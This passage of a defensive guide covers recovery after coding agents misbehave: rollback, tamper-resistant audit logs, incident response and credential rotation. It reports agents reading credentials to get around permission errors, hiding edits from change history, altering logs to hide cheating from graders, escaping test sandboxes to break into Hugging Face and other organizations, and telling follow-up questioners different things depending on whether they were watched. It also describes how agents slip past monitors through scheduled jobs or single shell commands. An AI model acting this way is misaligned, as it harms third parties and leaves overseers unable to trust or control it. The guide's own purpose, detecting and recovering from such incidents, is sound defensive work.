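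Both systems address failed tasks rather than misbehavior. An agent that has just read an administrator's log to get around a permission error isn't stuck and has no reason to ask for a rewind, so the owner needs a way to trigger one. After a suspected prompt injection, it is also safer to discard the notes, since a planted instruction could survive in them.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, so a test database or background process keeps running in its changed state. DeltaBox restores running processes as well as files. Zhuang and colleagues say it efficiently extends older checkpointing tools to agent sandboxes, but note that such tools do not address when to roll back or how the agent should continue afterward.

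For systems that no snapshot covers, researchers have borrowed ideas from databases, such as the saga, a long transaction split into steps that each have a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order. SagaLLM applies this to plans that several agents carry out together, such as booking a flight and a hotel for a trip. STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud services, undoes a repair that has made things worse and then tries another. Both depend on how well the undo steps work. Cancelling a hotel room may still incur a fee, and another guest may have taken the last room by the time the agent tries to rebook.

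### When the outside world stays changed

Restoring an agent's session can also lead to new damage, because it doesn't roll back external systems. Suppose the agent on the example laptop refunded a customer $40 at 09:25, and the developer later restored the session to 09:20. The payment service still has the refund on record, but the agent's context no longer includes it. If the agent resumes the task, it may well issue the refund again, and the customer will receive $80 in total. The same can happen with emails, orders and published packages.

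AgentRewind avoids part of this problem by taking the results of calls made before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating the calls. Calls made after the checkpoint are the dangerous ones, because they happened but are missing from the restored context. The agent may mention them in its note, but nothing ensures that it does.

The usual protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If a program retries a request with the same label, the service recognizes it and doesn't pay twice. This works for ordinary software, which resends the same request. But a language model writes the request again from scratch and may generate a new label or change a detail, in which case the service treats it as a new payment.

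Restoring a snapshot can bring back a one-time code or approval that the agent has already used, and a service that doesn't keep track of used codes will accept it again. The snapshot can also bring back a password that someone has since revoked. The agent then gets a permission error, which could set off another meltdown.

ACRFence, a research proposal from 2026, deals with this by recording irreversible tool calls where a restore doesn't affect them. If the restored agent repeats a recorded call, it gets the earlier result instead of running the call again. The system treats a different call as a new action that needs its own decision. The hard part is judging whether two differently worded requests mean the same thing. Without such a tool, the owner can check the payment service, the outbox and the code host for anything that happened after the snapshot, and tell the agent about it before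 letting it continue.

Rollback cannot restore secrecy, so returning the example laptop to its 09:00 snapshot would do nothing about the four credentials that the agent read at 09:12. The restore could also erase the transcript that shows those reads, so the developer has to save it first. Snapshots and backups also prolong the exposure, because a payment key deleted from the .env file remains in every older copy of the disk, and an agent or thief with access to one can still read it.

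## Audit logs that show what the agent read and did

After an incident, the owner needs to know which secrets the agent read, where data went, what changed, which credentials the agent used, and whether the agent or its user took each action. The transcript contains only part of this information, even if the developer saves it before restoring the disk. Other records cover most of the rest, but the owner has to turn them on before the session because nobody can recreate a list of file reads afterwards.

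### What each record shows and misses

| Record | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The user's request, the agent's tool calls and their output | What a script did without printing it |
| Operating-system record of processes and file reads | Which programs ran, and which files they opened or changed | Why they did so, or where the contents went next |
| Network log | Which addresses received data, when and how much | What encrypted traffic contained |
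| Cloud and code-host logs | Which credential made a request and what it changed | Who made it, if several people or programs share the credential |
| Credential-broker log | Each request the agent made through the broker | Requests with a credential the agent found elsewhere |

The transcript is weakest on secrets. If a script opens the SSH key and prints only "done", the harness records the command and the word "done". Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, note that a single shell command is enough to escape monitoring inside an agent framework. Their tool, AgentSight, watches from the Linux kernel instead:

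1. One probe copies the agent's messages to and from the model, at the point where they are unencrypted.
2. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections.
3. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.
4. A matching program links those events to the model's responses, using ancestry, timing and shared details such as file names.

In one staged attack, a project's README sent an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent uploaded a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole chain and condensed 521 events into 37. This shows the method can work, but one attack isn't enough to establish a detection rate. AgentSight's monitoring slowed three ordinary tasks by 2.9% on average.

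The filter in step 3 misses processes that the agent sets up but doesn't start itself. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give the example of an agent that installs an hourly scheduled job. The system's scheduler runs the job after the agent has exited, so it isn't a descendant of the agent and AgentSight ignores it. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. It traced the scheduled job back to the model exchange that created it, and did the same for an instruction that one session had left in a project file for a later session. AgentLoupe slowed the test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated processes or fail to spread when they should. A simpler option for most owners is to record every process on the machine and check for new scheduled jobs after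 each incident.

File-read records have gaps too. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tracker that covers ordinary reads and writes but not yet memory-mapped files, pipes between programs or network endpoints. An owner who watches only a list of credential files will also miss secrets the agent takes from elsewhere, such as the memory of running programs. Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview obtained some credentials this way, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

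Remote services often record less than their customers expect. By default, AWS's audit log leaves out reads of individual stored files, and the PostgreSQL database doesn't log queries. If a thief used the example laptop's database password to copy the customer table, the company might have no record of it.

### The example laptop at 09:12

Suppose the example laptop had kept all these records. Around 09:12, they might contain the following:

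| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:11:48 | Transcript | The tests fail because the database refuses the connection |
| 09:12:05 | Transcript | The agent runs a script that prints settings, and the output includes four secrets |
| 09:12:05 | Operating system | The script opens the .env file |
| 09:12:06 | Operating system | The script opens every file in the cloud credential folder |
| 09:12:09 | Network | The harness sends 38 KB to the model provider |
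| 09:12:31 | Network | A package installer that the agent started sends 6 KB to the package registry |

The transcript alone shows the developer which four credentials the script printed, but not whether the script, or any other command before 09:40, also opened the SSH key without printing it. The safe course is then to replace all eight credentials.

With file-read records, the developer may be able to leave the other four credentials unchanged, though the shared database password still has to change. This works only if the recorder covered the whole machine, was out of the agent's control, and ran from 09:00 until the developer had checked for leftover processes. The four credentials must also not have been in memory or environment variables that the agent could read.

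The network entries are less conclusive. The 38 KB probably included the script's output, sent as part of the next prompt. The 6 KB was probably a routine request, but encryption hides its contents. This uncertainty hardly matters for the four exposed credentials, because the developer has to replace them anyway. It would matter much more if the agent had read customer data.

### Telling the agent from its user

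The agent on the example laptop acts under the developer's identity, so the cloud log would show the same name whichever of them deleted something. Running the agent under a separate user account fixes this locally, since every process under that account belongs to the agent. For remote services, the agent needs its own cloud role and its own identity on the code host.

An agent's own identity distinguishes it from its user. To tell its sessions apart as well, the harness or broker can create a session identifier and attach it to each remote request. On AWS, for example, role session names appear in the audit log, so a name such as "agent-0900" for the 09:00 session connects an entry to the laptop's own records. The broker should set this name, because an agent that requests its own role credentials could choose a misleading one.

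Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives sample log entries with an identifier shared across logs, the agent's version, the user it acts for, the tool, its arguments and the time. The arguments are easy to overlook, but an entry like "Sent an email" is of little use without the recipient. One draft internet standard leaves such details out of its minimum fields.

Zhao then works through an invented company whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log, the approval server and the mail gateway all record the same recipient and file. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface logged a click under the user's account, so if the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy.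 A third email has no identifier, and the server has lost its log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it, even if every surviving entry is genuine.

If all of the agent's requests go through a broker, each one should appear in both the broker's log and the service's log. A request that appears only in the service's log means that someone has a copy of the credential or that the agent found a way around the broker. Comparing the logs can reveal a credential theft that left no trace on the laptop.

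### Records that the agent can't rewrite

An agent running with the user's permissions can edit Claude Code's transcript. Anthropic's system card reports that, in one case, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview kept its edits out of a project's change history.

The most useful protection is to send each entry to another machine as soon as the recorder writes it. The receiving service should let the laptop add entries but not change or delete them. An agent that later gains administrator rights can stop new entries but can't remove those already sent. If the recorder also sends a signal every minute, a missing signal warns that recording may have stopped.

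A hash chain makes later edits easier to detect. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from some data, and it changes if the data changes. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and the entry's contents. A toy version with three-digit hashes shows how this works:

hash = the last three digits of (7 × previous hash + entry's number)

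The chain starts from 1, and each entry has a number that stands for its contents. Suppose someone edits entry 2, which changes its number from 845 to 200.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Session starts | 312 | 319 | 319 |
| 2. Script opens .env | 845, then 200 | 078 | 433 |
| 3. Harness contacts the model provider | 127 | 673 | 158 |

If the log still lists 078 for entry 2, anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the edit. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can put in 433 and 158, and the chain will pass that check. Only a copy of 673 stored elsewhere exposes the change. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid but shorter chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes the audit log of a biosecurity screening tool, therefore has the verifier accept a latest hash and entry count from a separate source. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*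 (2026) suggests anchoring such a log in places such as timestamping services and public transparency logs, while keeping sensitive contents out of them. Real hash functions, unlike the toy one, make it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same hash.

A hash chain protects log entries after the harness writes them, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding harness aider to omit the model's reply from 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others. All 28 records still passed the hash chain check. None of the 16 agent frameworks the team audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

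Omissions also happen without tampering. SWE-agent, a research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or a similar one affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. On 115 deliberately altered records, two of the three AI reviewers each caught 49% of the alterations. One of them also flagged 5% of the clean originals, and the other flagged 20%. The third reviewer caught 85% of the alterations but flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers caught 37% of the alterations.

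Dai and colleagues had more success with a log kept outside the harness, covering its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. A program compared this log with the harness's record to find entries missing from either. In runs where they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. However, a model that knew the rules got a false entry past the original check in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence, although a stricter version later blocked this.

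For most workstation owners, a harness that produces false records is a smaller worry than an agent that edits files. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with the outside log and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. An operating-system log kept on another machine is therefore a better first safeguard than a sealed transcript.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

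On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident was in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

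Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search the records, and that the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and identified a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had collected credentials from a third party's system and changed account settings to make the system easier to reach.

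Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its red team, evaluations, training environments, subagents and other sources. Its description doesn't mention customers' conversations. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity.

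None of this would have been possible if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days. The January incident came to light about seven months later, though Anthropic had the evidence all that time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A network log could have revealed the incident sooner, because a sealed test machine should make no outside connections except to the model. The wider search probably couldn't detect every connection, since a text scan can't find one that a script made without printing anything.

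The incidents also show that a model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when told that operators wouldn't read the answer. When Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An agent's account of events can help the owner start an investigation, but the owner should check it against records the agent didn't write. This matters even for honest mistakes, because the agents that Jha and colleagues tested often left unsafe actions out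 of their final messages.

### What logging costs

Logs can spread secrets. The example laptop's transcript contains four, and sending it to a company-wide log server would let more people read them. Software can remove keys with a recognizable format before sending, but it will miss many ordinary passwords. It is safer to send only program names, file names, destinations and times to the shared server, and to keep full transcripts encrypted where few people can open them. File names and command lines still need checking, because people sometimes type passwords into commands.

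The owner can delete the contents of old log entries before deleting the entries themselves. In the aiAuthZ design, the chain covers a hash of each entry's contents, so the owner can erase the encrypted contents later and still verify the log. Someone can recover a short password from its hash by trying many guesses, so this works best for long random keys.

Detailed logging also reduces employee privacy, because a complete record of a workstation's files and connections shows how its user spent the day, including personal documents and medical appointments. If the agent has a separate account, the company can keep detailed logs for that account and record much less about the employee. But a scheduled job running under another account may be missing from the detailed log, so the company still needs a basic record of processes on the whole machine.

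Storage space is rarely an obstacle to logging. If a busy workstation records a million file events a day at 200 bytes each, the log grows by 200 MB a day, or 18 GB over 90 days before compression. Full copies of model traffic take more space. Dai and colleagues kept an outside log that was 2.78 times the size of the records it was used to check, partly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

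Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. A year is reasonable for bare events, since thieves sometimes wait months before using a stolen key. Full transcripts contain more secrets and personal information, which is a reason to delete them sooner, although Anthropic would have lost its January evidence under a six-month limit. The law offers little guidance for laptops. The EU AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest, and Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

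Alerts are only useful if someone acts on them. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Nobody can read every logged action, either. The reconstruction of the Hugging Face break-in alone covered about 17,600 agent actions. A small company could begin with one alert that goes off when a program opens a decoy credential file. Backup programs and virus scanners will set it off unless the owner makes exceptions for them, but no other legitimate program has a reason to open the file, so any other alert is worth checking.

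The decoy can also test whether logging still works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Afterwards, the only way to find that traffic was to search the raw transcripts. An owner who opens the decoy once a month and checks that the log entry reaches the other machine would discover a similar failure within weeks.

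## The first hours after misbehaviour is found

When someone notices a problem on the example laptop at 11:00, the session has been over for 80 minutes. The developer doesn't know whether anything the agent started is still running, or whether an attacker was involved. Either way, the first steps are to stop the agent, cut the network, save the evidence and move to a clean machine. The developer can then work out which secrets are exposed, remove what the agent left behind, clean or rebuild the laptop, and notify anyone affected. The order matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence of what happened.

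### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

Closing the terminal window may not stop everything. A script the agent started in the background can keep running after the harness exits, and an agent on a remote service keeps working when the laptop is closed. The developer should list the running processes, end the harness and everything it started, and cancel any remote tasks from the provider's website. If the agent has its own user account, ending every process under that account stops all its local work except scheduled jobs that run under another account.

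The owner can either kill the agent's process or suspend it. A suspended process keeps its memory, which may hold secrets or the addresses it contacted. Most owners can't use that memory, so killing is the better default. An agent in a virtual machine is an exception, because the owner can pause the whole machine and save its memory in a snapshot. An owner who isn't sure anything is wrong should still stop the session, since restarting a harmless one usually takes only a few minutes.

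Next, the developer turns off the Wi-Fi and unplugs any network cable. Professional investigators sometimes leave a machine connected to watch an intruder, but an owner working alone has little to gain from this. Disconnecting is better than shutting down, because a shutdown erases the memory and a restart may run something the agent added. Disconnecting doesn't stop a thief from using a copied credential elsewhere, and it stops the laptop from sending log entries to another machine, so the developer has to save the latest ones locally.

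The evidence to save includes the transcript, the harness's settings and memory files, the shell history, and lists of running processes, open connections and scheduled jobs. A full copy of the disk is better, but copying 500 GB at 200 megabytes per second takes about 42 minutes, and the developer shouldn't wait that long to revoke credentials. They can save the small files first, then revoke credentials from another machine while the full copy runs. These copies contain live secrets, so the developer should keep them on an encrypted drive. Cloud services and code hosts may delete old log entries, so their logs are worth exporting the same day.

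The developer should revoke credentials and sign in again only from a clean machine. A program still running on the laptop could record a new password as the developer types it, and a new token would probably end up in the same folder as the old one. A second computer is best, though a phone is enough to change a password or sign out other sessions. A new user account on the same laptop is less safe because a program with administrator rights can read its files.

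### Why the same agent shouldn't repair the damage

Asking the agent to fix what it broke is convenient but risky, because its context still contains whatever caused the problem, such as a planted instruction or a wrong assumption. It also has the same access as before, and a repair may require more. Every file it writes can overwrite deleted data that might otherwise be recoverable. Its account of events may also be incomplete, as the tests by Jha and colleagues showed.

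A few agents have also interfered with records. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed to alter records of tool use changed the logs its graders and monitors saw. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a separate investigation based on public data, also found that agents had tried to delete evidence. These were research models in unusual tests, so an ordinary coding agent may do this far less often, but its owner can't tell from the agent's own summary whether it has tampered with records.

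AI can help read thousands of log entries. It is safer to use a new session that works on copies of the evidence, with no credentials and no network access for its commands, because if the saved transcript contains a planted instruction, the new session may follow it too. It can suggest repairs, but the owner should carry them out.

### How far each credential got

The response to an exposed credential depends on how far it traveled. The deadlines in this table are rules of thumb.

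| Level | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | The agent's account could open the file, but complete records show that it didn't | Leave the credential in place |
| Read | A record shows that the agent or its script opened the file, but the value appears in no output | Replace it within a few days |
| Sent to the model provider | The value appears in the transcript or in logged model traffic | Replace it within a day, unless it expires sooner |
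| Sent elsewhere | The value appears in an upload, a message or a public repository, or nobody can explain a connection made after the read | Revoke it at once, even if a service goes down |
| Used | A service's log shows a request that nobody can account for | Revoke it at once, along with anything it could have issued, and find out what the request changed |

If the record that would rule out the next level is missing, the owner should assume that the credential reached that level. On the example laptop, this makes the logs very valuable:

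| Credentials | With the transcript only | With file-read and network records too |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sign-on session, static cloud key, database password, payment key | Treat as sent elsewhere | Sent to the model provider |
| GitHub token, SSH key, publishing token, browser cookies | Treat as read | Within reach |

If the developer has only the transcript, they have to revoke the first group immediately, which stops the four services that share the database password. They would have time to move those services to a new password first if they had full records.

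Only the package installer's 6 KB request remains unexplained in the network record. If the installed packages account for it, the first group stays at the third level. Otherwise the four credentials move up to "sent elsewhere", and the developer has to accept the outage.

In both cases, the developer should also check the services' own logs for signs of use. The payment service lists every charge and refund, and the cloud log shows most changes made with the key. The database's log may not record queries, so it may be inconclusive.

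### Whether the model's context counts as disclosure

Owners can reasonably disagree about the third level. Strictly, sending a secret to the model provider is disclosure, because the provider didn't have it before. The provider may also store the prompt, and some of its staff may be able to read it. Hugging Face appears to take this view. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts it as a benefit that the company analyzed the break-in with a model on its own servers, so none of the credentials in the attack logs left its environment.

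One objection to treating every secret sent to a provider as a full breach is that agents send them all the time. Roleke, a blogger, put realistic fake secrets in six projects and used a proxy to log everything the coding agents sent to their providers. When he asked the agents to look around the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project, in every run. If each of these counted as a full breach, developers would have to revoke credentials after almost any setup session, and many would probably stop reporting them. The provider is also a known company with a contract, and it has much less reason than a thief to misuse a payment key.

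A sensible compromise is to treat a secret the agent has read as disclosed to one known party, the model provider. Long-lived production secrets then need replacing, but without the outage that an emergency revocation can cause. A test password or a credential that expires the same evening usually needs no action. The copy in the transcript on the owner's disk is often the greater danger, because later sessions and malicious software can read it. That copy remains even if the model runs locally and the provider never receives the secret.

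*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for human resources systems. The assistant later admitted the leak. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor with a product called AI Scout, and no outside investigation seems to have confirmed it.

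If the account is accurate, every secret in those files reached at least the third level. The assistant's admission is a reason to check the network and service logs, but it can't establish whether anyone else received or used the secrets. The exposure began with the first of the ten sessions, so investigating only the last one would start too late. If the company had replaced a password after the third session without blocking access to the file, the fourth could have exposed the new one. Udinmwen writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so a rule that blocks access to the file is more dependable than telling the agent not to do it again.

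### What a session leaves behind

Some of the agent's changes keep working after it has stopped. The best way to find them is to compare the places below with a copy from before the session. File dates are less reliable because a program can easily change them.

| Leftover | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| New keys and accounts | Keys, users and roles in the cloud account; SSH keys, tokens and authorized apps on the code host; forwarding rules in email | They can keep working after the owner has changed every password |
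| Scheduled tasks | The system's scheduler, login items and background services | They run a script when no agent is open |
| Repository hooks and workflows | Git hooks, build scripts and automated checks | They run at the next commit or build, sometimes on a colleague's machine |
| Shell profiles | Startup files in the home folder | They run whenever a terminal opens |
| The agent's memory | Memory and instruction files in the project and home folders | They can pass a planted instruction to a later session |
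| The agent's settings | Saved approvals and connected tools | They can let a later session act without asking |

The owner should look for new keys and accounts before creating replacement credentials, because someone who still has access through a new administrator account may be able to read the replacements.

Saved approvals can also contain secrets. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask about a command again, it saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. A developer who then adds every file to Git can publish the password with the code. Apiiro, a security vendor, found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that some were in Git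 history, shared settings files or stored chat transcripts. Deleting the current settings file therefore doesn't remove every copy.

Instruction files are another place to search for secrets. ironPeak's author found database passwords and API keys in his own Git history, and he lists project instructions and tool configuration among the places where secrets collect. Radware's *The New .env*, another vendor's study, examined repositories that had leaked a credential through an agent's instruction file. In two thirds of them, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation. A developer who checked only the README and setup guide would miss most of these credentials.

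### Cleaning or rebuilding, and whom to tell

If the agent worked in its own container or virtual machine, the owner should save the evidence and then discard the container or machine. The decision is harder if the agent worked directly on a laptop. The owner can reasonably clean the laptop, by removing what the agent left behind and restoring changed files, if the agent had no administrator rights, the records are complete and nothing suggests an attack. If the agent ran malicious software, gained administrator rights or worked during a gap in the records, the owner should erase the disk and reinstall the system, which may take most of a day.

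A rebuild can bring the problem back if the owner restores the whole home folder from a recent backup. It is safer to restore a backup made before the first suspicious session, then copy newer work across, checking any scripts and settings. On the example laptop, the developer could probably justify cleaning with full records. With only the transcript, rebuilding is safer, because a script could have installed something without printing anything.

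The developer should tell the company at 11:00, before revoking anything. Colleagues need to know that shared credentials are about to stop working, and one of them can start revoking from a clean machine while the developer saves evidence. The company may also need to contact service providers and customers. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company may be unable to rule out that someone used the exposed database password to read customer data, so it should get legal advice that day instead of waiting for proof.

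### How OpenAI and Hugging Face recovered

The most thoroughly documented recovery from agent misbehavior was on servers, after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. A workstation owner is unlikely to face hundreds of such agents, but would have to make the same decisions as the two companies about when to stop, what to replace and how much to rebuild.

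OpenAI could have stopped earlier activity on 27 June, when an alert led responders to a test run in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had created administrator accounts on the service the day before, and they kept using the service until their traffic overloaded it on 4 July.

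On 5 July, responders found signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version without the shared credential that agents had misused was running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again.

The rebuild had closed one weakness, but the agents found another in the same service. OpenAI also says that the main model involved had been training while agents could use the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. The model may have learned to look for such routes, which rebuilding a server can't undo. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages, so the tests resumed before anyone had dealt with the agents' behavior.

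On 13 July, agents stole a parent credential, the key that the service used to sign administrator tokens, and OpenAI didn't notice. On 19 July, agents running a different model in another test found the key material in a part of the service's storage that required no login, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. Revoking every existing token would not have prevented this while the service still accepted the key.

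An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC that day, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause suspicious activity if they can't establish that an alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. The rule covers alerts from a system that monitors models' reasoning, but this alert came from a different tool. If the same limit had applied, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

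The second cleanup was much broader than the first. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the models and disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had used for messages. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It later removed the package service from that research environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model and related models were shut down, but OpenAI found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

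Saved evidence also helped OpenAI discover its own part in the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that the company had already done so because of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realized the two incidents were the same.

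According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, after they had been active inside its systems for about two and a half days. It closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It told the public about the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whether customers' data had been affected, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It later concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests.

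The rebuild covered about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a story from The Register. The figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), to which Hugging Face contributed. SANS, a security training organization, also attributes it to Hugging Face, so these accounts probably share a single source. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions rebuilt servers but gives no proportion. The figure is credible, but it's unclear whether it refers to machines, clusters or something else.

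Staff did much of that rebuilding because they couldn't tell whether code they found was hidden malicious software or left over from the agents' hacking tests. They could check software that Hugging Face had already published instead of rebuilding it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that staff compared the packages with their expected digital fingerprints and found no changes.

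Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base and matched them with its own logs. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for the analysis, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on its own servers, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company has since joined OpenAI's program for trusted cyber defenders, which may make refusals less of a problem in future incidents.

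The analysis also changed the list of secrets to replace. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets because the agents had encoded and encrypted much of their traffic. A company that relied on such a search would not have replaced the rest.

Hugging Face seems to have had little deliberate destruction to repair. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This applies only to cloud requests. The agents also started privileged containers on Hugging Face's systems and proposed a change to its private code, but the change never became part of the product. Even a company that loses almost no data may have to rebuild a large part of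 its systems, because it can't be sure what the intruder took or left behind.

In September, the Swarm traces investigators found Hugging Face keys in public web links that the agents had created. Hugging Face had seen the same material during its own investigation but didn't know about this set of links, which had been online for more than two months. The keys no longer worked by then because the company had revoked them in July, which didn't require finding every copy.

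## Rotating secrets: order, cost and incomplete rotation

Revoking a credential usually takes a minute or two. Most of the work in a rotation is finding every program that uses the credential and switching each one to a replacement. Small mistakes are easy to make, and since 2023 intruders have returned to several companies through credentials that the first rotation missed.

### Planned and emergency rotation

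A planned rotation keeps the old credential working until nothing depends on it:

1. The owner issues a new credential, with the same permissions or fewer.
2. The owner deploys it to every program and person that uses the old one.
3. The owner verifies that each of them works with the new credential and that requests with the old one have stopped.
4. The owner revokes the old credential.

AWS makes this overlap easy because a user can have two static keys at once and can deactivate one before deleting it. If a program that still needs the old key then fails, reactivating the key usually fixes it. Many databases accept only one password per account, so the owner creates a second account with the same permissions and moves the services to it one by one. The third step can take weeks, because a billing job that runs once a month won't show up in a day of logs and will fail at its next run if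 the owner has already revoked the old password.

An emergency rotation begins by revoking the credential, which stops everything that depends on it. The owner then issues, deploys and verifies a replacement. Changing a database password may not be enough, because databases generally keep existing connections open. A thief who has already logged in keeps access until an administrator closes the connection.

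HashiCorp's Vault is a central store from which programs can fetch their secrets. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* tells the owner to find what depends on the leaked secret, change the secret, update Vault and remove any copies from documents and code history. Its sample commands generate a random password and save it in Vault, but they don't change the password in the database. Until someone does that, the database will accept the old password and reject the new one.

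Removing the copies is less urgent than the guide implies, because a revoked password is harmless unless someone has reused it. Blocking access to a leaked secret without revoking it is more dangerous. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports 10,000 working credentials on code servers and image registries that their owners had accidentally left open to the web. Some owners later closed off access, but in several cases the exposed credentials still worked.

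Planned rotation suits routine changes and credentials that have reached only the model provider. Emergency rotation is right when a credential may have gone elsewhere or someone has already misused it, because an overlap would give a thief more time to use the old credential.

### What to replace first

The owner should rotate parent credentials first, because a thief who holds one can issue new credentials as fast as the owner revokes the old ones. OpenAI's agents did this with a stolen signing key. The owner should next rotate credentials that could expose the replacements, such as a login to the server that will hold the new passwords, and then the rest in order of the damage they could do. As with the first revocations, the owner should do all of this from a clean machine, and should put new credentials on the compromised one only after cleaning or rebuilding it.

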